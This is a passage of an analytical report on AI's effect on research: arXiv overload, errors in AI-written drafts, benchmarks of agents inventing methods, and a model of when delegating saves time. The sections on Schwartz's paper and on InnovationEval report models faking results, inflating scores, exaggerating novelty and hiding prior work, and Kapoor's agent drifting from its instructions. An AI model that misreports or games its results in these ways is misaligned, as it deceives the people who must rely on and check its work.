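| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

AI can't explain all of this growth, since submissions have risen for three decades. From 2016 to 2024 they grew by about 9.6% a year. At that rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, so the old trend accounts for roughly a fifth of the increase since 2024. Help with writing doesn't explain all of the rest either, because AI also speeds up coding and analysis, which can lead to more papers worth posting.

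Still, moderators have to check the extra papers, whatever their cause. If each takes five minutes, the 19,800 additional papers a month take 1,650 hours, about the work of ten full-time employees. September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. According to Gault (2026), arXiv reports increases in "thin papers of narrow scope", studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small group of authors takes up much of the moderators' time, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

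Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to the hours volunteers can spare rather than to how much research people do. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, which penalises authors for moderators' mistakes. Submissions still reached a new record in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That isn't surprising, because a limit of two papers a month affects only very prolific authors.

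Conferences have the same problem. Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reports that ICLR rejected some papers early in November 2026 after record submissions, citing an "influx of poorly written AI-generated" work, and that authors complained the selection was arbitrary. Some reviewers also use AI. More than a quarter of the scientists in Liao and colleagues' study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this.

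### Errors in drafts and how to find them

An overstated result in an AI draft can do more damage than an invented reference, the best-known fault, because it affects what readers believe. Suppose the learning-rate project produced these results, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Loss, old schedule | Loss, new schedule | Gap between best and worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.42 | 3.37 | 0.02 |
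| Large | 2.81 | 2.80 | 0.03 |

An AI draft might state that the new schedule "significantly lowers the loss at every scale, by up to 5%". This reads well but contains three errors. The loss on the small model fell by 0.05, which is 1.5%, not 5%. On the large model, the difference is smaller than the gap between seeds, so it could be chance. "Significantly" also suggests a statistical test, and nobody ran one. An accurate version would report a drop of 0.05 on the small model and no clear difference on the large one.

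Fluent language makes such errors harder to notice. Three of the six writers interviewed for *LogicTree* said that AI revisions could read smoothly even when the reasoning was incorrect. Language editing carries the same risk on a smaller scale, for example when "may reduce" becomes "reduces".

Sometimes the results behind the text are false too. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* describes how the physicist Matthew Schwartz wrote a paper with Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, by supervising it like a graduate student. The model repeatedly faked results and skipped steps, and Schwartz spent more than 50 hours overseeing both the research and the writing. Newer models may need less supervision.

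Different errors need different checks, and an agent can prepare most of them.

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| A number in the text differs from the table | Have a script insert both from the same results file |
| The results file itself is wrong | Trace the main numbers back to the logs of the runs |
| A claim is too strong | List every claim in the abstract and conclusion beside the experiment that supports it |
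| The method section describes the plan rather than what happened | Compare it with the configuration files saved by the finished runs |
| An edit changed the meaning | Compare the versions and read every change to a number, a negation or a word such as "may" |
| A remark from the model or a placeholder remains | Search for typical phrases, then read the final PDF |

The last error, a leftover offer from the model to make further changes, is easy to fix. But arXiv treats it as proof that the authors didn't check the text, according to the blog Economist Writing Every Day. All listed authors then risk the suspension mentioned earlier, including those who never used the model.

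The hardest check to delegate is whether a paper's claims are stronger than its evidence supports. An agent can list the claims and find the matching experiments in minutes, but the researcher still has to decide whether, say, three seeds and two model sizes are enough to support each claim.

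## Can AI choose research ideas and design experiments?

AI can suggest plausible research ideas in minutes, but agents rarely turn one into a method that beats published work. In a test by Epoch AI, the best agent achieved 15% of the gain of a human-invented method. However, researchers at OpenAI credit an agent with helping to produce key insights for one of the company's newest models.

### Four decisions

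The researcher in the learning-rate project has to make four kinds of decisions, and a mistake in any of them can waste far more time than the decision takes.

| Decision | In the learning-rate project | What a mistake can waste |
|---|---|---|
| Which question to pursue | Whether learning-rate schedules are worth studying at all | The whole project |
| Which method to try | The shape of the new curve | The sweep |
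| Which experiment would tell | Which comparison would show that the shape matters | Runs that leave the question open |
| What the result means | Whether a small gain is real and worth following up | Later work that relies on it |

Suppose each project takes 100 hours and half of all projects succeed, so each success requires an average of 200 hours of work. If AI saves five hours of planning per project but its advice lowers the success rate to 40%, each success requires about 238 hours. If AI saves no planning time but raises the success rate to 60%, each success requires about 167 hours. Choosing ideas and designing experiments well therefore matters more than doing so quickly, and most studies measure quality.

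In a good experiment, rival explanations predict different results. Suppose the new schedule beats the old one by 0.05, but the old schedule did best at the highest of the four peak learning rates in the sweep. The old schedule might have done better at a higher rate, which could explain some or all of the gap.

| Explanation for the gap | Old schedule with higher peak rates | Both schedules with new seeds |
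|---|---|---|
| The new curve is better | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| The old schedule needed a higher peak rate | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
| The first seeds were lucky | Hard to interpret | Gap disappears |

The researcher needs both experiments to distinguish between the three explanations. An agent could produce twenty charts of the existing runs, but none of them would show which explanation is right.

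### AI ideas before and after testing

Experts rate AI research ideas highly at first, but less highly after someone has tried them. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from 49 experts in natural language processing, one each, with ideas an AI agent generated on the same topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their origin. Expert reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. They rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could be due to chance.

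Most of the human participants came up with their idea on the spot, so they may not have submitted their best. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on a topic were distinct.

In a second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 experts, who each spent over 100 hours implementing one and writing a short paper about it. Reviewers rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

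The human ideas also scored low, averaging about 4 out of 10 overall. The experts were carrying out ideas that weren't their own, whereas researchers normally change an idea as they work on it. Both sets of AI ideas came from a 2024 model. But the drop after testing is a good reason to distrust any study that judges ideas only from their descriptions, including those that use a language model as the judge.

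### Guessing which idea will work

If AI could predict results, a researcher could skip many of those 100-hour tests. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training. The language model had to predict which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The 1,585 test pairs came from papers published after the language model's training data ended.

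| Who guessed | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Language processing | 48.9% |
| GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool that finds related papers | Language processing | 64.4% |
| The same system | All test pairs | 77% |
| The same system | Unpublished ideas, some of them AI-generated | 63.6% |

The experts did no better than chance. They might do better on questions they work on every day, but the result suggests that people also find it hard to judge untested ideas. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model without such training, also did no better than chance, even with the same tool for finding papers.

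With 63.6% accuracy, the system picks the worse of two unpublished ideas about 36% of the time. It is therefore more useful for deciding which idea to test first than for deciding which to drop. It also compares only ideas that someone has already proposed, and cannot determine whether either is worth pursuing.

### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described by Owen and Bye in October 2026, tests whether an agent can invent a method. Agents had to improve post-training, the further training a language model gets after learning from a large body of text. They came up with ideas, wrote the code, ran experiments and interpreted the results, continuing until they succeeded or gave up.

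Owen and Bye compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem and gets little more than a score. SDPO also shows the model feedback on its attempt, such as an error message, and records how its predictions change. It then trains the model to make those better predictions without seeing the feedback.

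The two main agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and a strong existing method to beat. The measure of success was

share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline)

For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

Sol's method improved on the baseline, but Fable 5's did not. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

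Both agents nevertheless presented their work as a success. They inflated their scores with the repeated runs described earlier and exaggerated how new their methods were. Their reports gave detailed explanations of mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged existing work, even where the agents' own reasoning showed that they had built on it. The reports could mislead without containing a false sentence, so a person had to check every result.

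A lack of ideas was only part of the agents' trouble. Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO. It never credited SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of these models matched the original result.

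An AI can abandon a good idea because it misinterprets failed experiments. A few failures can mean that a method doesn't work, but they can also come from a bug or a wrong setting. Fable 5.1 dropped a method that was known to work. A researcher testing a new method wouldn't have a published result to reveal the mistake.

InnovationEval has tested only one invention so far, SDPO, which sets a high standard because it is a published success. The comparison leaves out researchers who spent similar resources and found nothing, so the 15% doesn't mean that agents are 15% as good as a typical researcher. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

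### Other tests of invention

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, used five methods instead of one. They started with 1,387 papers from leading conferences in 2025, had a model narrow these down to 90, and chose five by hand. For each paper, they kept the data, the baselines and the evaluation code but removed the authors' method. The agent had to invent a better method than the baselines, usually with one GPU and 12 to 24 hours. The five tasks have 39 sub-tasks, most of which test the method on another dataset or setting. (The benchmark *InnovatorBench* has an unrelated environment that is also called ResearchGym.)

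An agent running on GPT-5 tried each task three times. It beat the baselines in one of the 15 attempts, by 11.5%. On average, it produced valid results for only 26.5% of sub-tasks. Its scores stopped improving after about nine hours. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. All three models are about a year old.

In its one success, the agent beat the published solution to a task on explaining a model's predictions from measurements over time. If every attempt had a 1 in 15 chance of succeeding, whatever the task, ten independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. An unreliable agent can therefore be useful when someone can easily tell which attempt worked. But the agent may have succeeded only because this task was easier than the other four.

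ResearchGym also reports the agent's score divided by the published method's score. This ratio can be high even when the agent has invented nothing. If the baseline scores 80 and the published method scores 84, an agent that submits the baseline unchanged would get 0.95 on this measure and 0 on InnovationEval's.

Garikaparthi and colleagues found that the agents acted impatiently, managed time and computing power badly, were overconfident in weak hypotheses, and had difficulty coordinating parallel experiments. Long projects also involved more text than the models could process at once.

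Newer benchmarks give similar results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes 25 research challenges, published in November 2026, in which agents have 12 hours, H100 GPUs, and freedom to design their own experiments and metrics. All five models tested fell below the target. 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026), a Chinese news report, also reports discouraging results on MLS-Bench, whose 140 tasks require developing a better machine learning method rather than getting a higher score from an existing one.

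An agent's decisions can also differ from people's without being worse. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave agents research context comparable to what human researchers had for 152 ICLR papers, then compared their decisions. Across 456 attempts, the agents often failed to arrive at the key decisions in the papers. This shows that the agents work differently from researchers who write highly rated papers, but some of the agents' choices might have worked if someone had tested them.

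### Whole projects with an open question

The tests so far gave agents a score to improve, but much research has no such score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues, introduces "shadow evaluations" for such research. An agent gets the research question of a good unpublished paper and writes its own paper, which the original authors grade. They know the problem well and have more reason to read carefully than an overworked reviewer.

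Kapoor's team tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was about how to detect failures in a type of neural network. Nature Portfolio's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. It could start other agents, search the web and ask for a simulated peer review.

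The agent did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors, wrote a credible literature review and made some modest findings. It also caught its own fabrications and didn't cheat on its scores, so agents don't always make false claims like those seen in InnovationEval.

The original authors still gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had settled on a hypothesis too early, and when a method failed, it kept weakening its conclusions until they meant little instead of trying a different approach. It also reviewed its own work too leniently, drifted from its instructions, and left much of its time and computing power unused.

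Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were judging an AI's attempt at their own question. But Kapoor's team saw the same failures with a second model in a different setup. Some outside experts think a program with stricter controls on the agent would fix part of the problem, and the team is still improving its own program.

Instructions can also push agents towards small ideas. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) includes instructions for checking whether an idea is new. They sensibly warn the agent that the idea may exist under another name, may have failed when someone tried it, may be a minor variation of existing work, or may have appeared in a paper a few months ago. But if the idea already exists, they tell the agent to first consider improving it, applying it to a new domain, combining it with something else or scaling it up. An agent that follows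 these steps will often end up with another minor variation.

People supplied the research question in each of these tests, so none of them measures how well AI chooses one. In a broader test of office work, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards used for human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average, but that average also covers tasks such as graphic design, so it is only weak evidence of how well they plan research.

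### Ideas from AI that worked

At OpenAI, AI may be starting to get some of the credit for research ideas. Researchers interviewed for the company's November 2026 report credited people with the ideas it sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, according to The Rundown AI. The interviewees also complained about "AI slop", but one had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas.

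These accounts matter because they concern a leading company's main product rather than a benchmark. But they are people's memories of who contributed what, and "helped generate" could mean anything from proposing an idea to running the analysis that suggested it.

*AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system that proposed a method for matching images with text, reviewed the idea and tested it in stages. The method raised average recall from 32.84 to 34.69, or about 6%. In the developers' own comparison, the system had five recorded problems, such as unsupported claims, while other research agents had 11 to 27.

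Si and colleagues found larger gains in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a follow-up to their two studies of ideas. They built a program that implements and tests ideas from language models, then uses the results to search for new ones. Within ten rounds, it found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the standard method. It also cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. The models often proposed meaningful changes to the algorithms, but results usually stopped improving early in the search.

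An agent can find an improvement without coming up with a research idea. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists some of the changes that worked in Karpathy's autoresearch, including adjusted constants, one extra multiplier and a different random seed. Karpathy called the agents "cagey" on open-ended problems, and Prime Intellect's agents had the same weakness.

### Missing judgement or slow feedback?

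Before today's agents existed, researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) already considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. There are two common explanations for why the gap between the two remains.

One possible explanation is that language models lack research judgement. They are trained on thousands of papers, but papers mostly report what worked and leave out the abandoned attempts from which researchers learn when to persist and when to stop. If this is the main problem, agents should keep making poor decisions even when they have plenty of computing power and can test their ideas. Giving them the right idea shouldn't be enough to fix the problem either.

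The other explanation, which the LessWrong forum essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues for, is that judgement is trainable but the feedback is slow and expensive. To learn which ideas are good, a model needs results, which are scarce and arrive long after the idea. Suppose training requires testing 10,000 ideas. If each test takes ten seconds, as it might for a GPU kernel, the tests take 28 GPU hours. If each takes 3,000 GPU hours, the budget for one InnovationEval project, they take 30 million GPU hours, which would cost $60 million at $2 an hour.

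If slow feedback is the main problem, AI should already produce good new ideas where they can be tested quickly, and its judgement should improve fast when it can learn from past results. Some evidence supports both predictions. In October 2026, OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs that a computer can check. Wen and colleagues' system improved to well above chance after training on the outcomes of 6,000 pairs of ideas, while o3, a stronger model, stayed at chance without that training.

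Agents' behaviour during projects points more to missing judgement than to slow tests. Kapoor's agent could have run more experiments but left its budget unused, and Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that works. Faster tests alone wouldn't have corrected either decision. Using test results as a model's reward can also teach it to settle for simple ideas that are likely to work. When Si and colleagues trained a model this way, its average idea improved but, for that reason, its best ideas did not.

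The two explanations could both be true. A model may lack judgement today because nobody has yet paid for enough feedback to train it. The evidence from predicting results suggests that models can learn at least part of judgement from feedback. It's less clear whether they can learn to choose questions, because a question's value may take years to become apparent and depends on what other researchers do with the answer.

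Researchers could learn more by repeating InnovationEval with several hidden methods and testing two changes separately. One test would give the same agents ten times as much computing power. The other would keep the computing budget fixed but use a model trained on the results of many earlier projects. If only the trained model does better, the agents needed better judgement and could learn it. If only the extra computing power helps, they mainly needed more chances to test their ideas.

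The LessWrong essay also points out that AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. An agent that implements an idea, runs the experiment and reports anything odd lets a researcher find out sooner whether the idea was good. In the learning-rate project, the researcher could ask for ten alternative curves, discard the ones that already exist, and have an agent test the rest on a small model overnight. The researcher would still have to decide which curve deserves a larger run, but could use the small-model results to choose.

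## Which properties of a task predict how much AI speeds it up?

Verifiability has the most evidence as a predictor of how much AI speeds up a task. AI tends to save more time when a person or a program can easily check the result. Task length also matters, but AI can speed up very short tasks as little as very long ones. A simple model of the time a person spends on a delegated task explains why.

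### Expected time and the break-even rate

The model applied earlier to OpenAI's success rates treats instructing, attending and checking as one overhead. Here, a is the time for instructing and attending to the agent, c the time for checking its result, T the time the task takes by hand, and p the chance that the agent succeeds. The person still does the whole task by hand after a failure. On average,

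expected human time = a + c + (1 − p)T

Delegating saves time only if

p > (a + c) ÷ T

The right-hand side is the break-even rate. The table applies the model to two three-hour tasks, using OpenAI's success rates for monitoring training runs and for inference and serving code. All the times are assumptions.

| | Monitoring | Serving code |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand (T) | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Instructing (a) | 0.25 hours | 0.5 hours |
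| Checking (c) | 0.25 hours | 1 hour |
| Success rate (p) | 79% | 25% |
| Break-even rate | 17% | 50% |
| Expected human time | 1.13 hours | 3.75 hours |
| Speed-up | 2.7 | 0.8 (slower) |

Serving code gets more checking time here because someone has to test it under realistic load. With the half-hour overhead assumed earlier, delegating it was slightly faster than working by hand, so the same success rate can save or lose time depending on the overhead.

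### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out failures that the person doesn't notice. Suppose 5% of the monitoring results are wrong but pass the check, and each adds eight hours of work later. The average task then takes 0.4 hours longer, and the speed-up falls from 2.7 to 2.0.

The model also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless. In August 2025, METR published a test in which an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, tried to make 18 requested changes to two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per change on average. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts by hand and found none ready to merge. If the success rate is zero, the model predicts that delegating only wastes time. But METR estimated, very roughly, that a person could fix the average attempt in 42 minutes. Delegating would then save time if instructing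 the agent and checking its work took less than the remaining 36 minutes.

Retrying after a failure requires another check, so it is worth doing if the second attempt's chance of success is higher than c ÷ T, which is 8% for the monitoring task and 33% for the serving task. That chance is usually lower than the first attempt's, because a failure suggests that the task is too hard for the agent. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, a first attempt would succeed 50% of the time, but a second attempt after a failure would succeed only 17% of the time. Giving the agent an error message that identifies the problem could raise that figure.

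Running agents in parallel lets a researcher work on other tasks while waiting for one to finish, but each agent still needs instructions and checks. If each monitoring task takes 1.13 hours of human time, a researcher can complete about seven in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running. Switching between agents would probably lower that number.

### Verifiability and speed of feedback

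A quick test reduces the time a person spends checking the agent's work. It also lets the agent find and fix mistakes before the person sees the result, which raises its success rate. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the migrations between PyTorch and JAX described earlier, where a second round of work helped only when the agent had to run the original code and compare its own against it.

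AI has also improved quickly at tasks where tests are easy to build. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress: a general index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on these measures. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can often check the answer.

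The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, doesn't fit the pattern. It tests whether models can write working machine learning code, and a program scores the results, but progress on it did not accelerate. Models get five attempts and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

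Models do worse on tasks that need a person's judgement to score. In METR's November 2026 tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

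An automatic test can also cover too little of what people need. In METR's August 2025 evaluation, 38% of the agent's attempts passed tests written by the projects' developers. METR reviewed 15 attempts by hand, four of which had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, and METR judged that one had not implemented the core function correctly. The passing attempts still needed less repair, an estimated 26 minutes compared with about 48 for the failed ones.

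Newer agents do better, but METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers still would not merge roughly half of their changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Documentation and formatting matter less in a script for one experiment, so tests may predict the usefulness of research code better than these results suggest.

Fast feedback lets an agent try many ideas and keep the best. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) compared agents running on 2024 models with 61 human experts on seven machine learning engineering tasks. Both groups could score their progress as they worked. Most of the agents' solutions were no better than the starting code, but the agents submitted new ones over ten times as fast as the experts and occasionally found a very good one. On the task of speeding up a kernel, agents running on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each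 beat all nine experts who tried it.

AI can speed up a task even when feedback is slow. Hugging Face's data agent found a better mixture even though each test took more than a day. The model above leaves out this waiting because it takes little of a person's time. Slow feedback is a bigger problem when the agent needs hundreds of results to find something that works.

### Length

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when the best models had horizons of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

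Length also has an effect in the other direction, because instructing and checking take up a smaller share of a long task. The table assumes that they take half an hour for every task and that

success rate = horizon ÷ (horizon + task length)

This is a curve of the type METR fits to its data, but with an invented slope.

| Task length | Success rate, 4-hour horizon | Speed-up | Success rate, 24-hour horizon | Speed-up |
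|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89% | 0.9 | 98% | 1.0 |
| 1 hour | 80% | 1.4 | 96% | 1.9 |
| 2 hours | 67% | 1.7 | 92% | 3.1 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1.6 | 86% | 3.7 |
| 8 hours | 33% | 1.4 | 75% | 3.2 |
| 16 hours | 20% | 1.2 | 60% | 2.3 |

Even the better agent doesn't speed up half-hour tasks, because instructing it and checking its work take as long as doing the task. Of the task lengths shown, two-hour tasks gain most with the shorter-horizon agent, and four-hour tasks gain most with the longer-horizon agent. In practice, longer results usually take longer to check, so the largest gains would shift towards shorter tasks for both agents.

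OpenAI's success rates fall as tasks get longer, as expected, but this pattern is weaker for very short tasks. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes, length barely predicted how hard the task was for AI. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

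A large amount of work can be a short task, in METR's sense, repeated many times. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Rating web pages for FineWeb-Edu was similar, because each page was a separate short task and the model never had to keep track of a long project.

In RE-Bench, the agents of 2024 gained less from extra time than people did. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were spread over separate attempts, of which only the best counted, so this wasn't a test of one continuous 32-hour project, which would require people to build on what they had already learned. Current models do much better, and Kinniment and colleagues found that they usually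 match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

There is little evidence on tasks that take weeks. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR also points out that, unlike its tasks, most projects that take people months require collaboration.

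Horizons are better for comparing models over time than for predicting whether an agent can do a particular six-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but an error as large as the typical difference between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's Joel Becker also told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

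### Clear requests and unwritten context

A clear request takes less explaining and makes the agent less likely to solve the wrong problem. In the literature search tests, for example, GPT-5.6-Sol did much better on questions that named a dataset than on questions that set boundaries on what to include. METR's original study of time horizons also found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

But agents can fail on clear requests. METR judged that all 18 requests in its August 2025 test were clear and required no private knowledge. One asked for a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji, gave the function's name and inputs, and linked to related code. The agent's attempts still fell short of the projects' standards, so stating clearly what the code should do may not be enough.

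When a task depends on unwritten context, instructing the AI takes longer, and the time the task takes by hand depends on how well the person knows the project. Suppose the monitoring task takes a newcomer three hours by hand but takes a researcher who knows the project only one. If the AI's success rate is the same for both, and each spends half an hour instructing it and checking its work, the speed-up is 2.7 times for the newcomer and 1.4 times for the researcher.

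The drop in scores when ARE-bench checked for earlier project decisions fits this explanation, as does the smaller gain from AI in older code repositories. OpenAI's agents, however, are particularly good at troubleshooting the company's private infrastructure, probably because the information they need is written down in logs, code and documents they can read. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes a similar distinction from the social sciences between work that people can reduce to explicit steps and work that depends on tacit knowledge. It offers the distinction as a way to decide what to delegate, not as a measured result.

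Vague requests and missing context may help explain why agents do worse at work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the best models in September 2026, extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes, which was based on its own employees' tasks. The ratio is uncertain because the benchmark figure is extrapolated and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But such a large gap suggests benchmark results are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up ordinary work.

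### Novelty and the cost of errors

Agents tend to do worse on new ideas than on familiar work. In InnovationEval, the agents fell far short of a published method they had never seen. Two results don't fit this pattern. In RE-Bench, the agents' winning kernels were better than anything the experts wrote. OpenAI's agents usually fail at serving code or need help with it, even though much of it uses known techniques. Novelty seems to matter less when a program can test each attempt in seconds.

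The cost of an error affects how much checking is worthwhile, not how often the agent succeeds. As Feng and Liu put it, a buggy prototype costs an afternoon, while a flawed research claim can mislead a whole field. A check is worth making if it takes less time than it saves on average:

time for the check < reduction in the chance of an undetected error × hours the error would cost

Suppose half an hour of extra checking lowers the chance of an undetected error from 10% to 2%. The check saves time on average if the error would waste more than 6.25 hours (0.5 ÷ 0.08). It would therefore be worth doing before a week-long training run, but not for a throwaway plot.

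Throwaway dashboards fit this rule because people can accept them after a quick look. Google's identifier migration fits it less well, because the developers estimated that AI halved their total time even though mistakes in the code could have affected live systems. Existing tests and gradual releases limited the damage from mistakes, so the developers could delegate the work without checking everything from scratch.

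### Why the properties are hard to separate

People choose which tasks to delegate, and this can hide how much a task's properties affect AI's success. Suppose an agent would succeed on 70% of all routine tasks and 30% of all open-ended ones. If researchers delegate every routine task but only the most suitable open-ended ones, on which it succeeds 60% of the time, their company's records will show a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 40. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI avoids this problem, but only if people don't withhold from the trial the tasks they most want to do with AI, as some did in METR's second trial.

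AI companies can also use automatic tests as rewards in training, which gives models more practice on checkable tasks. This makes it hard to tell how much of the advantage on these tasks comes from the agent running a test as it works and how much comes from earlier training. The migration result supports the first explanation, because only the procedure changed. WeirdML offers some support for the second, because progress on it did not accelerate even though a program scores the results.

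Many properties also occur together. A kernel task is usually clear, self-contained and quick to test, while choosing a research question is none of these, so comparing the two can't show which property matters most. Time horizons may also mix the effect of a task's length with the effect of its subject. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 may have done badly on tasks of two to four hours because Anthropic avoids training its models on cybersecurity. If so, the low scores are weak evidence about the effect of length.

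A better experiment would vary each property separately. Researchers could write one clear request and one vague request for each of 100 tasks, provide an automatic test for a random half of the clear requests and a random half of the vague ones, and measure how much human time each of the four combinations takes. This would show whether a good test can make up for a vague request, which comparisons between different kinds of work cannot show.

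### What better models would change

Task length will probably be the first of these properties to become a weaker predictor of speedup. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every few months, they will become less likely to fail an eight-hour task merely because it is long. A task's dependence on written context should also matter less as agents get better at searching a project's files and earlier conversations. Decisions that nobody wrote down will remain a problem, though agents may learn to ask about them.

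Verifiability could come to affect success rates less. METR suggested in August 2025 that language models might learn to judge qualities such as good documentation well enough to provide a training reward when there is no automatic test. The improvement in designing evaluations shows that progress is possible on tasks without such tests, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America. The future effect of novelty is harder to predict, because better models may still need many slow experiments to learn which new ideas work.

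Checking time will matter more as success rates rise. With a perfect agent, the expected human time is a + c, so the speed-up can't exceed T ÷ (a + c). For the serving task above, raising the success rate from 25% to 100% turns a slowdown into a twofold speed-up.

Researchers can safely check less only if they have good evidence that errors are rare, and this evidence takes work to collect. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of an agent's results contain a hidden error, they would have to carefully examine about 300 randomly chosen results and find no errors (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They would have to do this again when the agent or the type of work changes. That effort is rarely worthwhile for a routine script, but a company that runs thousands of similar experiments could spread it over all of them.
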